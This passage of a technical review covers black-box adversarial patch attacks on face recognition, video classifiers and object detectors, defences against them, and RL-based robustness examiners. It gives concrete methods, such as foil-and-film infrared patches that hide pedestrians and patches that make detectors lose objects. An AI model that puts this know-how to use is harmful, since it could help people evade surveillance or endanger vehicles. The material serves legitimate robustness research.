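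Printing a patch adds errors in position and colour. To make the pattern less sensitive to small shifts, the group halved the pattern's resolution at each drawing step and enlarged it again, which smooths out fine detail. In digital tests, moving the finished patch by 5 pixels, about a fifth of its shorter side, reduced dodging success to 79% on FaceNet and 53% on ArcFace50, so the smoothed patterns still depend on accurate placement.

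For the physical tests, they printed patches on photo paper and filmed people wearing them.

| Victim model | Frames with successful dodging | Frames with successful impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 100.00% | 83.33% |
| ArcFace34 | 75.29% | 65.08% |
| CosFace50 | 61.95% | 46.71% |
| Commercial service | 33.16% | 25.23% |

These figures are shares of video frames in which the person faced the camera, and the group started with attacks that had already worked digitally. They therefore measure how well a successful patch survives printing, not how often an attacker could produce one. Dodging success on FaceNet fell to 92% when the person's head was turned 25 degrees and to 36% at 45 degrees. Changes in lighting hardly affected dodging on FaceNet but halved the impersonation rate, to 41%.

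The traffic-sign test used the same method with a 30×15-pixel patch on photographs of Chinese signs. The surrogates were YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, and the victim was NanoDet, a detector small enough to run on a phone. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 68.57% of images with a mean of 36 queries, and targeted attacks succeeded on 45.62% with a mean of 45. In successful attacks, NanoDet still detected the sign but misclassified it, for example labelling "no U-turn" as "give way". The test was purely digital, so it is weak evidence of how the attack would work on a real sign seen from a moving car.

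### LogoStyleFool: a stylised logo in the corner of a video

An attacker without surrogate models can instead query the victim model to find evidence for the target class to put in a patch, as *LogoStyleFool* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does. Its victims are C3D and I3D, two networks that classify the action in a short video clip. Each clip has 16 frames of 112×112 pixels, or about 600,000 colour values. The logo stays in the same place throughout the clip, so the agent makes one set of choices for all 16 frames.

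The attack has three stages.

1. **Find styles.** Start with a small image of random colours, stretch it to the size of the clip, and query the victim model. Change blocks of colour, keeping changes that raise the target class's score, until the model gives it the target label. Repeat this from new random images to get five style images.
2. **Choose the logo.** An LSTM agent like PatchAttack's picks a horizontal and a vertical position, one of five sizes, one of 100 real logos and one of the five styles. Style transfer then redraws the logo so that its Gram matrices resemble those of the style image while its outline stays recognisable.
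3. **Refine the pixels.** Add a small wave-like pattern to the logo, or subtract it, and keep the change if the target class's score rises. Repeat with other patterns until the attack succeeds or reaches the limit of 300,000 queries.

The agent chooses from about 18 million combinations, far fewer than the 3 × 10¹⁰ for a single PatchAttack patch. The third stage is a random search, so the whole attack resembles the untried hybrid of ready-made texture and random repainting, but for video.

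For a targeted attack, the agent's reward is

R = ln p(y_t) − μ_a × k²hw − μ_d × d

where p(y_t) is the target class's score, k²hw is the logo's area in pixels (its original height and width, h and w, scaled by k), and d is its distance in pixels from the nearest corner of the frame. Untargeted attacks replace the first term with ln(1 − p(y₀)), where y₀ is the original class. The first two terms have the same form as in PatchAttack's reward for plain rectangles, and the third keeps the logo out of the way.

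Cao and colleagues set the area penalty's weight, μ_a, to 0.004 and the distance penalty's weight, μ_d, to 0.2. The largest logo (32×32) receives a penalty 1.8 larger than the smallest (24×24), so it has to raise the target class's score by a factor of six to be worth choosing. Moving a logo 10 pixels further from the corner adds 2.0 to the penalty, which requires a factor of seven. Removing the area penalty raised the share of targeted attacks that succeeded by the end of the agent's stage from 9% to 17%, and removing the distance penalty instead raised it to 19%.

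The reward for targeted attacks also requires more information than the stated threat model allows. Cao and colleagues say that the attacker sees only the top label and its score, but a targeted attack needs the target class's score from the start, when another class is on top. The untargeted version mostly fits the stated limits.

### What the refinement stage adds

The next table shows targeted success on 100 videos from each of two standard sets of action videos. The LogoStyleFool results are for the version that limits how far the refinement can change any one pixel value.

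| Victim model and videos | PatchAttack, coloured rectangles | LogoStyleFool after the agent's stage | LogoStyleFool after refinement | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 6% | 9% | 49% | 26,382 |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 2% | 6% | 42% | 22,856 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 4% | 14% | 63% | 19,254 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 14% | 18% | 69% | 19,584 |

The agent alone rarely produced the target label, and most of the success came from the refinement. But when Cao and colleagues skipped the first stage and used random style images instead, targeted success against C3D on UCF-101 fell from 49% to 29% and the mean number of queries rose to 42,250. The agent's style images therefore carried useful evidence for the target class.

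In untargeted attacks, the agent succeeded on 81% to 96% of videos by the end of the second stage, using fewer than 1,000 queries on average. Refinement raised success to between 97% and 100%. The first stage took about one query per style image in these attacks, because random colours almost never look like the original action.

The comparison with PatchAttack doesn't test its dictionary, because Cao and colleagues used only the version with coloured rectangles, which was already weak at targeted attacks on photographs. Adapting it to video may also have made the task harder. In the C3D test on UCF-101, PatchAttack's videos scored about 15 times worse than LogoStyleFool's on a measure of flicker. That would be odd if the rectangles stayed still, so perhaps they changed from frame to frame, which would have made the search much larger.

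In their follow-up, *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (2024), Tang, Cao and colleagues use coloured rectangles again. They also write that PatchAttack reached only about 10% success in targeted attacks on ImageNet. This seems to be a misreading, since Yang and colleagues give 10% as the average area covered.

### Random search on video

Patch-RS was a stronger competitor. In their supplement, Cao and colleagues report that it succeeded on 76% of videos with a mean of 4,273 queries while covering the same area. They don't say which test this was, but 76% is higher than any of LogoStyleFool's targeted rates, and the query count is less than a quarter of LogoStyleFool's usual number. They object that Patch-RS's square of random colours looks unnatural, while a logo in the corner could pass for part of the video.

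Tang and colleagues kept the agent but replaced the search in the first and third stages with changes to whole squares of pixels, which is closer to what Patch-RS does. They tested the new attack, SLA, on both victim models with four sets of videos, for a total of eight targeted tests. The results below are averages of their figures.

| Attack | Mean targeted success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
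| SLA | 52.9% | 12,047 |
| Patch-RS | 54.1% | 15,239 |

SLA had a higher targeted success rate than Patch-RS in five tests, a lower one in two and the same in one. The largest gap was for C3D on Kinetics-400, a dataset with 400 action classes, where Patch-RS reached 59% and SLA 39%. The combination of agent, logos and style transfer therefore gave no clear gain in targeted success over random search with freely chosen pixels, but it used about a fifth fewer queries. SLA was more reliable in untargeted attacks, with success rates of 95% to 100%, compared with 64% to 98% for Patch-RS.

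The logo's main benefit may be that people notice it less. Tang and colleagues asked participants to rate how hard it was to notice something odd in a video, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Videos averaged 4.2 with a logo in the corner and 2.7 with one in the centre. This supports the penalty on distance from the corner, but it doesn't show that a stylised logo is less noticeable than a Patch-RS square in the same corner, because the test didn't include one.

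### Patch defences on video

Cao and colleagues tested LogoStyleFool against two defenses, Local Gradients Smoothing and PatchCleanser. PatchCleanser masks different parts of the image in two rounds to find a prediction that no longer depends on the patch. Averaged over targeted and untargeted attacks, LogoStyleFool fooled the defended models on 39% to 55% of videos, depending on the test, compared with 29% to 42% for PatchAttack's rectangles.

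These figures can't be compared with the undefended ones to measure how much each defence helped. A semi-transparent watermark, one of the other attacks tested, fooled C3D on an average of 24% of UCF-101 videos without a defence and 41% with Local Gradients Smoothing. The defended tests may count only videos that had already fooled the undefended model, since the increase seems too large to come only from errors caused by the defence.

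Without its refinement stage, LogoStyleFool averaged over 58% in the defence tests. This suggests that refinement, which makes most targeted attacks possible, also makes the logo easier to neutralise, probably because it adds the kind of fine noise that Local Gradients Smoothing detects. Patch-RS did worse against this defence in Tang and colleagues' tests, fooling the defended models on only 22% to 33% of videos, compared with 43% to 56% for SLA.

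## Object detectors: infrared patches and the defences against patches

Every victim model so far, except the traffic-sign detector that Wei and colleagues attacked, makes one prediction for a whole image or clip. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and drops those that score below a threshold. In a hiding attack, the patch has to remove a person or a car from that list.

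This is harder than changing one label. According to *DPatch* (2018), an early patch attack on detectors, Brown and colleagues' sticker failed against the detector Faster R-CNN, which classifies about 20,000 regions of each image, far more than one such patch can affect. The patches in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) therefore have to lower the confidence of every predicted box below the threshold.

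The natural reward for a learning agent is the drop in the highest confidence among the boxes on the object, but this can hide progress. If two boxes on a pedestrian have confidences of 0.90 and 0.85, a patch that cuts the first to 0.10 lowers the maximum by only 0.05. The object's size and angle in the image also change as it or the camera moves, so a patch that works in one frame may fail in the next.

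Most detector tests report average precision (AP), and a lower AP means a stronger attack. At a given confidence threshold, precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found. AP averages precision over all levels of recall as the threshold falls. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

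### Gray blocks for an infrared camera

RLP, a reinforcement-learning attack from 2024, hides pedestrians from infrared detectors. Printed colours have little effect on a thermal camera, which records heat radiation. A surface's brightness in the image depends on its temperature and its emissivity, which is how readily it gives off radiation. People normally look bright, but a low-emissivity material looks dark even on a warm body. RLP uses a cloth of aluminium foil and fibreglass, with a gray value of about 0.1 (where 0 is black and 1 is white), and a transparent window film, with a value of about 0.3.

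The patch consists of equal square blocks inside a fixed area on the person's body. A deep Q-network (DQN) places them one at a time, moving up, down, left or right and choosing a gray value for each new block. With two materials, each giving one gray value, the network has eight possible actions. Earlier blocks stay in place, so the patch is a single connected shape, which is easier to attach to clothing than scattered pieces.

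The reward for each step is the fall in the detector's confidence:

r = c(before) − c(after)

A move outside the permitted area receives a reward of −1 instead. An episode ends when the confidence reaches its target or the agent runs out of steps.

Suppose the confidence starts at 0.90 and goes to 0.84, 0.86, 0.60 and 0.45 as the agent lays four blocks. The rewards are +0.06, −0.02, +0.26 and +0.15, which add up to the total fall of 0.45. PatchAttack's agent gets one reward for all its choices, but here the separate rewards show that the third block helped most. A useless block earns nothing and delays later rewards, which a DQN discounts, so training favours short sequences. Rewarding each block separately takes one query per block, so an episode of 20 blocks would take 20 queries, and training runs 600 episodes per batch of images.

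The state looks too narrowly defined. It contains only the current block's position and gray value, which gives 50 states for a 5×5 grid and two materials. With eight actions, the agent has 400 predictions to learn, few enough to store in a table instead of using a neural network. This state also leaves out the person's appearance and the blocks already laid, although both affect the next reward. Another passage describes the state as all the blocks in the covered area, which would be much larger but still leaves out the person. An agent that always started from the same block would lay the same pattern on everyone. That might be an advantage in practice, because the wearer can't rearrange the foil for every frame.

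### What the infrared attack achieved

The RLP agent trained on 877 street images from a thermal camera and was tested on 378 others, which contained 618 people at least 120 pixels tall. It used a 5×5 grid whose side was 26% of the person's height, so each block is about 10 pixels wide on a person 200 pixels tall.

YOLOv5's average precision (AP) fell from 95.7% to 45.4%, and the attack hid 68.3% of the people the detector had found before. AP stayed above the roughly 30% that losing so many people would suggest, because a person counts as hidden once the confidence drops below 0.5, while correct boxes with lower confidence still count towards AP.

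Larger patches worked better, and so did dividing the area into more blocks, up to a point. Gray values near 0 or 1 had the most effect, while values close to the body's own brightness had little. Dark values are easier to produce, because a material that looks nearly white usually has to generate its own heat. Adding more gray levels changed the results very little.

The arrangement of the blocks mattered much more. Covering the whole area with blocks of gray 0.1 hid only 33.0% of people and left AP at 73.9%, so leaving gaps in the right places roughly doubled the success rate. A 5×5 grid with one material has about 34 million patterns, few enough that a simple random search might also do well, although the agent did beat random arrangements. It also beat earlier infrared attacks that used particle swarms and differential evolution. Those attacks used different materials and shapes, so the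 comparison doesn't show that the DQN searches better.

In the physical test, people held or wore a 40×40 cm patch 1 to 10 metres from a phone's thermal camera. The attack succeeded 75.8% of the time indoors and 79.6% outdoors. Both rates are higher than the digital one, which is unusual because physical conditions normally weaken a patch. The test used only 112 frames from three videos, and frames taken two seconds apart in the same scene are not independent. The patch also worked less well when the viewing angle changed. The RLP paper suggests covering the whole body so that some of the pattern faces the camera from every side.

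### PatchBandit

Few other groups have used reinforcement learning to attack detectors. The best documented attack on ordinary photographs is PatchBandit, which MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*. A bandit is the simplest kind of reinforcement-learning problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, with no later states to plan for.

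PatchBandit's bandit chooses only the position. Each round works as follows.

1. Describe every position on a grid by four features, such as its overlap with the object's box and the contrast of the image there. Draw a set of weights for these features from a bell-shaped distribution, and choose the position with the highest weighted sum.
2. Make several noisy copies of the patch, query the detector with each, and move the patch's pixels towards the copies that lowered the confidence most.
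3. Use the best reward to update the distribution of weights. As evidence builds up, the distribution narrows and the draws vary less.
4. Enlarge the patch if several rounds have brought no progress.

The reward is the drop in the highest confidence, across all boxes, for the image's original top class. An attack succeeds if that confidence falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower, which is much stricter than RLP's limit of 0.5.

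| Victim model | Success | Success without the features | Median area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 78.9% | 8.32% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 89.6% | 0.92% |
| YOLOS, a transformer | 59.1% | 61.3% | 8.32% |

Removing the features the bandit uses to learn where to place the patch never lowered success by more than 0.1 points on any detector. The features clearly helped only on Faster R-CNN, where they halved the median number of queries from 353 to 177. Most of the attack's strength therefore seems to come from the pixel search and the growing patch.

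For YOLOv5, MohajerAnsari and colleagues give a median query count of 1,079 in one table and 49 in another. The 49 is almost certainly the number of rounds, because 49 rounds of 22 queries, plus one query for the clean image, make exactly 1,079. The same formula gives the 177 queries for Faster R-CNN from 8 rounds.

The group uses the figure of 49 queries to claim that PatchBandit needs over a thousand times fewer queries than *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), a black-box attack that searches the inputs of an image generator for a natural-looking patch and takes about 110,000 queries. With 1,079 queries, PatchBandit needs about 100 times fewer. It also makes a new patch for each image, while *Patch of Invisibility* makes one patch for many images, so after about 100 images PatchBandit would have used just as many queries.

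Its success rate also counts attacks that change an object's label without hiding the object. In one example, a patch changed a boat with a confidence of 0.91 into a cat with 0.92. This counts as a success because the original class has gone, but a car using this detector would still detect an obstacle. In a small physical test with a printed patch, YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle a chair or a television, but it still labelled two new bottles "bottle", with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, so neither of those would count as a success under the group's own test.

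### Textures and patches from gradients

Attacks that cover a whole vehicle or outfit mostly use methods other than reinforcement learning. CAMOU, described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), comes closest to a learned black-box attack. It trains a substitute network to predict the detector's score from a vehicle's texture and background, then uses the substitute's gradients to improve the texture. *ACTIVE* (2023) computes gradients through both the detector and the program that renders the vehicle. *VFACamou* (2026) trains a generator to make camouflage for a 3D human model seen from drones, varying the viewpoint, scale and lighting.

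Gradients are still the standard way to train ordinary detector patches, too. A recent example is AdvAD, which Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They trained one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, and tested whether it transferred to a third detector, SSD. The table gives AP averaged over all object classes in the COCO photographs.

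| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gray | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| AdvPatch, trained on YOLOv5 | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| AdvAD | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

AdvAD lowered AP on SSD, the only detector here that it didn't train on, by about five points more than the older AdvPatch did. Its main new idea, adjusting the weight given to each detector during training, contributed very little, since removing it raised AP by less than half a point on every detector. Training on both SSD and YOLOv5 reduced SSD's AP to 21.0%, about 11 points lower than training without access to SSD's gradients.

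AdvAD needs no queries to the victim model and uses the same patch on every image. These are large advantages over an agent that starts again on each image, and they probably explain why so few groups have tried reinforcement learning on detectors. Zhu and colleagues also printed their patches and photographed them in real scenes, but they show the results as pictures, without success rates.

### Training detectors on patches

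Adversarial training is an obvious defence for detectors too. Adding RLP patches to YOLOv5's training images raised the detector's AP under attack from 45.4% to 92.3%, with no loss on clean images. The RLP paper doesn't make clear whether a new agent was trained against the hardened detector, as an attacker certainly would do.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of contest in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. They trained a patch against YOLOv10, hardened the detector by training it on the patch, and repeated the cycle with a new patch. YOLOv10's AP for people was 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with plain gray patches. When each round of hardening used a single patch, the trained patches lowered AP by another 0.10 on average. Keeping patches from earlier rounds in the training set helped, but the detectors recovered only part of their accuracy.

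In *PBCAT* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues try to protect detectors against clothing textures as well as patches. For about half of the objects in the training images, they choose a random square near the centre of the object's box and divide it into 64 smaller squares. They change each colour value by up to 64/255 in the 32 squares with the largest gradients, where changes affect the detector most. They also add faint noise of at most 4/255 per value to the whole image, and train the detector on the result.

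They tested Faster R-CNN against three attacks that hide people from the detector. AdvPatch is a square patch, AdvTexture is a repeating pattern that covers an outfit, and AdvCaT resembles ordinary camouflage. The table gives AP for people. Clean AP was measured on the photographs used for AdvPatch, while the two clothing attacks were tested on computer-generated people.

| Defence | Clean | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
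|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Jedi, which masks suspicious areas | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training with faint noise | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Defences that find and remove patches failed completely against clothing, probably because clothing has no small, unusual region to remove. Training on square patches alone also failed, with an AP of 35.4% under AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector's. Adding the faint noise raised this to 72.8%, and choosing the squares by gradient raised it to 77.6%.

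The protection varied between detectors. On DN-DETR, a transformer, PBCAT reached 56.8% under AdvCaT but only 16.8% under AdvTexture.

All these attacks used the defended detector's own gradients, which makes them demanding tests. Li and colleagues also tried two patches transferred from other detectors, and both almost entirely failed. They also tested videos of people wearing printed adversarial clothing, and the defended detector found the people in most frames. None of the tests used an attack that learns from queries.

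### A defender that moves to look again

In REIN-EAD, the learning agent is the defender. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different group from PatchAttack's, describe it in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*. The system views an object, makes a prediction, then moves the camera and views the object again, combining what it has seen so far. In face recognition it can take up to 16 steps, with limits that prevent it from turning the camera until the patch is out of sight.

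The agent's reward at each step is

r = L(previous prediction) − γ × L(new prediction)

where L is the prediction error during training and γ is the discount factor. This is nearly the reverse of RLP's reward. RLP's agent earns credit for each block that makes the detector less certain, while this one earns credit for each view that makes it more accurate.

The detection test used 41 vehicle models in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a patch on the vehicle's side covering 25% of its box in the first view. Four white-box attacks lowered an undefended YOLOv5's AP from 81.0% to between 28.5% and 38.9%. With REIN-EAD, AP stayed between 82.0% and 82.9%, close to its clean result of 83.2%. (This AP is an average over several overlap requirements, most of them stricter than the usual half.)

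Some of this protection comes from having more views, but the face-recognition tests suggest that learning matters too. A patch designed to work from many angles had a 76.8% success rate when the defence combined views from random camera movements, and 7.4% against the full system.

The detector results may still be too optimistic, because the attacks were designed to fool YOLOv5 alone. In a test on classifying 3D objects, attacks on the whole defence succeeded 29.0% of the time, compared with at most 4.3% for attacks that ignored the defence. REIN-EAD also needs a movable camera and enough time to capture several views, so it suits a robot better than a fixed security camera.

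The main tests of PBCAT and REIN-EAD did not include a reinforcement-learning attack. The closest was NAttack, which uses queries to learn a probability distribution over pixel changes. With REIN-EAD in place, NAttack succeeded on at most 3.9% of faces and 3D objects, but Yang, Wu and colleagues did not test it on their object detectors.

### Defences that make gradients hard to use

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences, including two certified ones, on 11 detectors. They trained all their patches with the detectors' gradients. Without a defence, AP for people averaged 30.7%. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5%, and PAD raised it to 76.1%.

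Zheng and colleagues then designed attacks against the defences themselves. PAD held up well, which they attribute to the large segmentation model inside it, because that model makes useful gradients hard to obtain. Another defence, DIFFender, gained some protection from its randomness, which makes training a patch against it harder.

An attacker who learns only from outputs doesn't need those gradients and could average over the randomness with extra queries. PAD's resistance may therefore be weak evidence of how it would do against an attack like PatchBandit or RLP. Its slowness may protect it more, because PAD takes about 32 seconds per image. At that speed, PatchBandit's median of 1,079 queries for YOLOv5 would take nearly ten hours for a single photograph.

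## Agents as robustness tests: the adversarial examiner and RLAB

Developers usually test an image classifier on a fixed set of images and report its average accuracy. Shu and colleagues, whose policy network was later reused in PatchAttack, warn that an average can hide a dangerous failure. In their example, a self-driving car is tested on a million ordinary road scenes and one with a baby in front of the car, so a model that never brakes would score 99.9999%.

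They propose an adversarial examiner, a program that chooses each new test based on how the model did on the earlier ones. They compare it to an interview, in which the next question depends on the last answer, while a fixed test set is more like a standardised exam. The examiner's score is

E = mean over objects z of [max over s of L(f(g(z, s)), y(z))]

Here z is a 3D object, s is a set of scene settings such as lighting and camera position, g renders the picture, f is the classifier, y is the true label and L is the loss. An ordinary test averages over both objects and settings, while the examiner averages over objects and searches for the worst setting for each one.

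An adversarial attack searches for a failure close to one starting photograph. The examiner instead searches the whole range of rendering settings, so it can find a general weakness, such as trouble with bright light. In each of a fixed number of rounds, it picks settings, renders the object, reads the classifier's score for the true class and updates itself.

The published algorithm returns the loss from the last round, not the largest loss from any round. If the experiments followed it, the results reflect each examiner's final loss, and some earlier rounds may have found worse failures.

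### Two examiners on ShapeNet

Shu and colleagues tested the idea on ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models of 51,190 objects in 55 classes. They rendered ten training images of each object with random settings and trained two classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet34. The examiners then controlled nine settings: the strength of the sun and of a lamp, the lamp's position, and the camera's position and rotation.

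The reinforcement-learning examiner picks one of 100 values for each setting, which gives 10¹⁸ combinations, and trains its LSTM with REINFORCE. The other examiner uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model that predicts the loss at untested settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests the settings where the predicted loss plus a margin for uncertainty is highest, which favours settings where the classifier seems weak or the prediction is uncertain.

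The table gives the average score for the true class, so a lower number means a harsher examination.

| Classifier | Examiner | Start | 100 rounds | 300 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 63.98% | 65.91% | 18.92% | 2.27% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian | 60.05% | 43.58% | 29.98% | 25.43% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.03% | 68.58% | 38.86% | 13.13% |
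| ResNet34 | Bayesian | 64.19% | 54.89% | 48.07% | 45.55% |

The Bayesian examiner found weaknesses sooner, but the reinforcement-learning examiner found much worse ones by the end. However, it worked in batches of 32, so its 500 rounds probably used 16,000 images, compared with about 500 for the Bayesian examiner. With one image per round, the reinforcement-learning examiner would have made only about 15 updates, too few to learn much. If it did use 16,000 images, the Bayesian examiner was far more efficient per query.

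AlexNet scored lower than ResNet34 in every column, but the gap ranged from 3 to 20 points, so an auditor could trust the ranking of these two classifiers more than the size of the difference. The test was small, with one object per class. Shu and colleagues chose the object the classifier recognised most confidently, which makes the low final scores more striking.

Airplanes held up well because they have distinctive features from every angle. Barrels and bowls did badly because both look like plain round shapes from below. The method assumes that a person could still name the object under every setting, but a person might also mistake a barrel seen from below for a bowl. Shu and colleagues report no test with people, so some of the low scores may come from pictures that nobody could label reliably.

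### Does the examiner find weaknesses that are really there?

ResNet34 networks trained on fewer images per object did worse under examination. After 200 rounds of reinforcement learning, the score was 63.8% for the network trained on ten images per object and 18.9% for the one trained on a single image. All the networks made the same number of passes through their training data, so the single-image network also had only a tenth as much training. Without ordinary test scores for these networks, it is hard to know whether the examiner found specific weaknesses or just a classifier that was worse overall.

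Planting a known weakness is a better check. Shu and colleagues trained a network only on views with camera elevations between −30° and +30°, then let the examiner use elevations from −90° to +90°. For a can, the failures included two large groups, one seen from above and one from below, as expected. However, the missing views made up two thirds of the range, so most random tests would have landed on them too. A weakness confined to 1% of the range would have been a much harder test.

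In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) deliberately created a weakness in networks trained on real photographs by removing faces turned far to one side, roughly a tenth of the training set. They then tested the networks on pairs of simulated faces, each pair showing the same person from the front and at an angle. The networks matched the pairs less well when the face was turned to the side missing from their training. A simulator can therefore expose a weakness that comes from real data, although this test swept through the head angles and didn't need a learning agent.

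Their agent searches the simulator's settings with a policy gradient until it finds a face that the network gets wrong. A second program then tests the neighbouring settings on a grid, spreading outwards from each new failure. This produces a connected region of failures, which is more useful to a developer than a single bad image because it shows where not to rely on the model.

### Examiners that ask questions

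More recent examiners test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one model learns to write questions about a photograph, the model under test answers them, and a third model checks both the question and the answer. The reward for a question is

R = λ₁ × (δ₁ + δ₂) × V × (1 − C) − λ₂ × (1 − V)

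V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The agent therefore earns a positive reward only for a valid question that the model gets wrong. One δ term is larger when the question differs in meaning from earlier successes on that photograph, and the other is larger when its opening words are rare. Without these terms, the agent could keep asking variations of one question that the model gets wrong. Shu and colleagues' examiner has no such term, and its tests gradually concentrated on a few weaknesses.

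Deciding what counts as a failure is the hard part. Jain and colleagues used a separate model to judge the final results and had people check a sample of its judgments. People agreed with the model 75% of the time on whether an answer was wrong, so the failure rates must include a fair number of judging errors. *FuzzingRL* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a question writer to prefer questions with high failure scores.

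### RLAB's loop

A group at Hewlett Packard Enterprise has developed RLAB, an examiner for ordinary photographs. It began with a 2022 workshop paper, *Measuring Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, and grew into a platform that Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and Mousavi (2024) recommend RLAB for audits in a presentation, *Learn how AI hackers detect fragility and how to thwart them*, and argue that fixed test sets miss distortions that occur in real use.

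RLAB spreads faint noise over many tiny squares anywhere in the image, so it isn't a patch attack. It is closer to a norm-bounded attack, although it has no fixed limit and is designed to keep the L2 distance small. The fullest description is in *Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023).

1. Divide the image into squares. A 224×224 image has 12,544 squares of 2×2 pixels.
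2. For each square, measure how much adding a little noise would change the true class's score, and how much removing earlier noise would change it.
3. Make two ranked lists. One starts with the squares where new noise would do the most damage, and the other with the squares where the existing noise matters least.
4. Let the agent choose a number N from 1 to 8. Add noise to the top N + 1 squares on the first list and restore the top N on the second.
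5. Classify the new image. If the label is still correct, go back to step 2.
6. Once the label is wrong, clean up by removing noise that the attack no longer needs. Start with the square that saves the most L2 distance for the smallest change in the scores.

In the 2025 version, the agent separately chooses how many squares to distort and how many to restore, but it must distort more than it restores.

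PatchAttack's agent has to find good positions by trial. In RLAB, a ranking determines the positions, and the agent decides only how far down each ranked list to go.

RLAB can undo earlier noise at any step by restoring squares, so the group considers it enough to look one step ahead from the current image. A chess program, by contrast, searches many moves deep because it can't take a move back.

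The agent is a Dueling DQN, a variant that predicts one value for the current state and an adjustment for each action, then combines them. If the state is worth 20 and the adjustments are +1 for N = 2 and −1 for N = 6, the predictions are 21 and 19. The network can therefore learn that an image is close to being misclassified without trying every N on similar images. Its input is the two lists, the class scores and the L2 distance at each of the last four steps.

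The group also tested a fixed N in place of the agent's choices. The fixed rule took 210 queries on average and reached an L2 distance of 5.62, compared with 169 queries and 4.03 for the agent. Learning therefore reduced queries by about 20% and distortion by 28%, which is useful, but most of the attack's performance comes from the ranking.

### The reward and the robustness score

RLAB rewards the agent for shifting probability away from the true class with as little added distortion as possible. Sarkar and colleagues measure the shift with a quantity they call probability dilution (PD):

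PD = −1/ln(1/p_g) + 1/ln(1/p₁) + … + 1/ln(1/pₙ)

R = ΔPD / ΔL2

Here p_g is the true class's score and p₁ to pₙ are the scores of its strongest rivals. Suppose one step lowers "goldfinch" from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises "bee eater" from 0.04 to 0.08. If we count only that rival, PD rises from −9.18 to −4.09. If the step adds 0.1 to the L2 distance, the reward is about 51. Lowering "goldfinch" from 0.50 to 0.40 would increase its term in PD by only 0.35, so the reward is by far the largest for the first reductions in a confident prediction. This effect is even stronger than in PatchAttack's reward.

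Some minus signs in the published formulas are probably misprints, because they would punish the agent for succeeding, yet the attack works. The 2023 papers put one in front of the ratio. The 2025 paper drops that one, but its formula for targeted attacks puts one in front of the target class's term.

Dividing by ΔL2 is a more serious problem. The agent can add noise to the same square several times, and restoring the square removes all of it. A step that restores such a square can therefore lower the total L2 distance even if it distorts more squares than it restores. ΔL2 is then negative, which penalises the agent for making progress. The group points out that restoring these squares reduces the net increase in L2 distance, but doesn't say how the reward handles a decrease.

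The robustness score is the smallest L2 distance at which RLAB makes the classifier fail, averaged over many images. It is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because RLAB may miss smaller distortions that would also work. *Robustness and Visual Explanation for Black Box Image, Video, and ECG Signal* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2024) extends the same measure to video and ECG recordings.

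Most of the published tables compare attacks on one classifier. An audit needs to compare several classifiers under one attack, and the group's papers give much less evidence of that kind.

### Results on ImageNet

The agent trained on 80% of ImageNet's validation set, and the group tested it on 1,000 of the remaining images with a limit of 3,500 queries. It fooled ResNet-50 on all of them, averaging 178 queries and an L2 distance of 2.48. The largest distance was 4.74, less than half the distance produced by shifting every colour value by 8/255, a barely visible change.

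The table compares RLAB with four other norm-bounded attacks. LeBA and CG-Attack use surrogate models, while SimBA repeatedly picks a pattern from a fixed set and tries adding it to the image or subtracting it.

| Attack | Untargeted on ResNet-50: queries | Success | Targeted on Inception-V3: queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAB | 178 | 100% | 180 | 100% |
| LeBA | 178.7 | 99.9% | – | – |
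| CG-Attack | 210 | 97.3% | 2,447 | 92.9% |
| Square Attack | 401 | 99.8% | 1,112 | 100% |
| SimBA | 1,665 | 98.6% | 6,569 | 71.7% |

By the group's count, RLAB tied with LeBA in the untargeted test and far outperformed every other attack in the targeted one. The group also lists PatchAttack's 983 queries but credits the figure to LeBA's paper. On VGG-16, CG-Attack needed fewer queries than RLAB, 77 compared with 98. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, RLAB averaged 60 queries and an L2 distance of 1.3.

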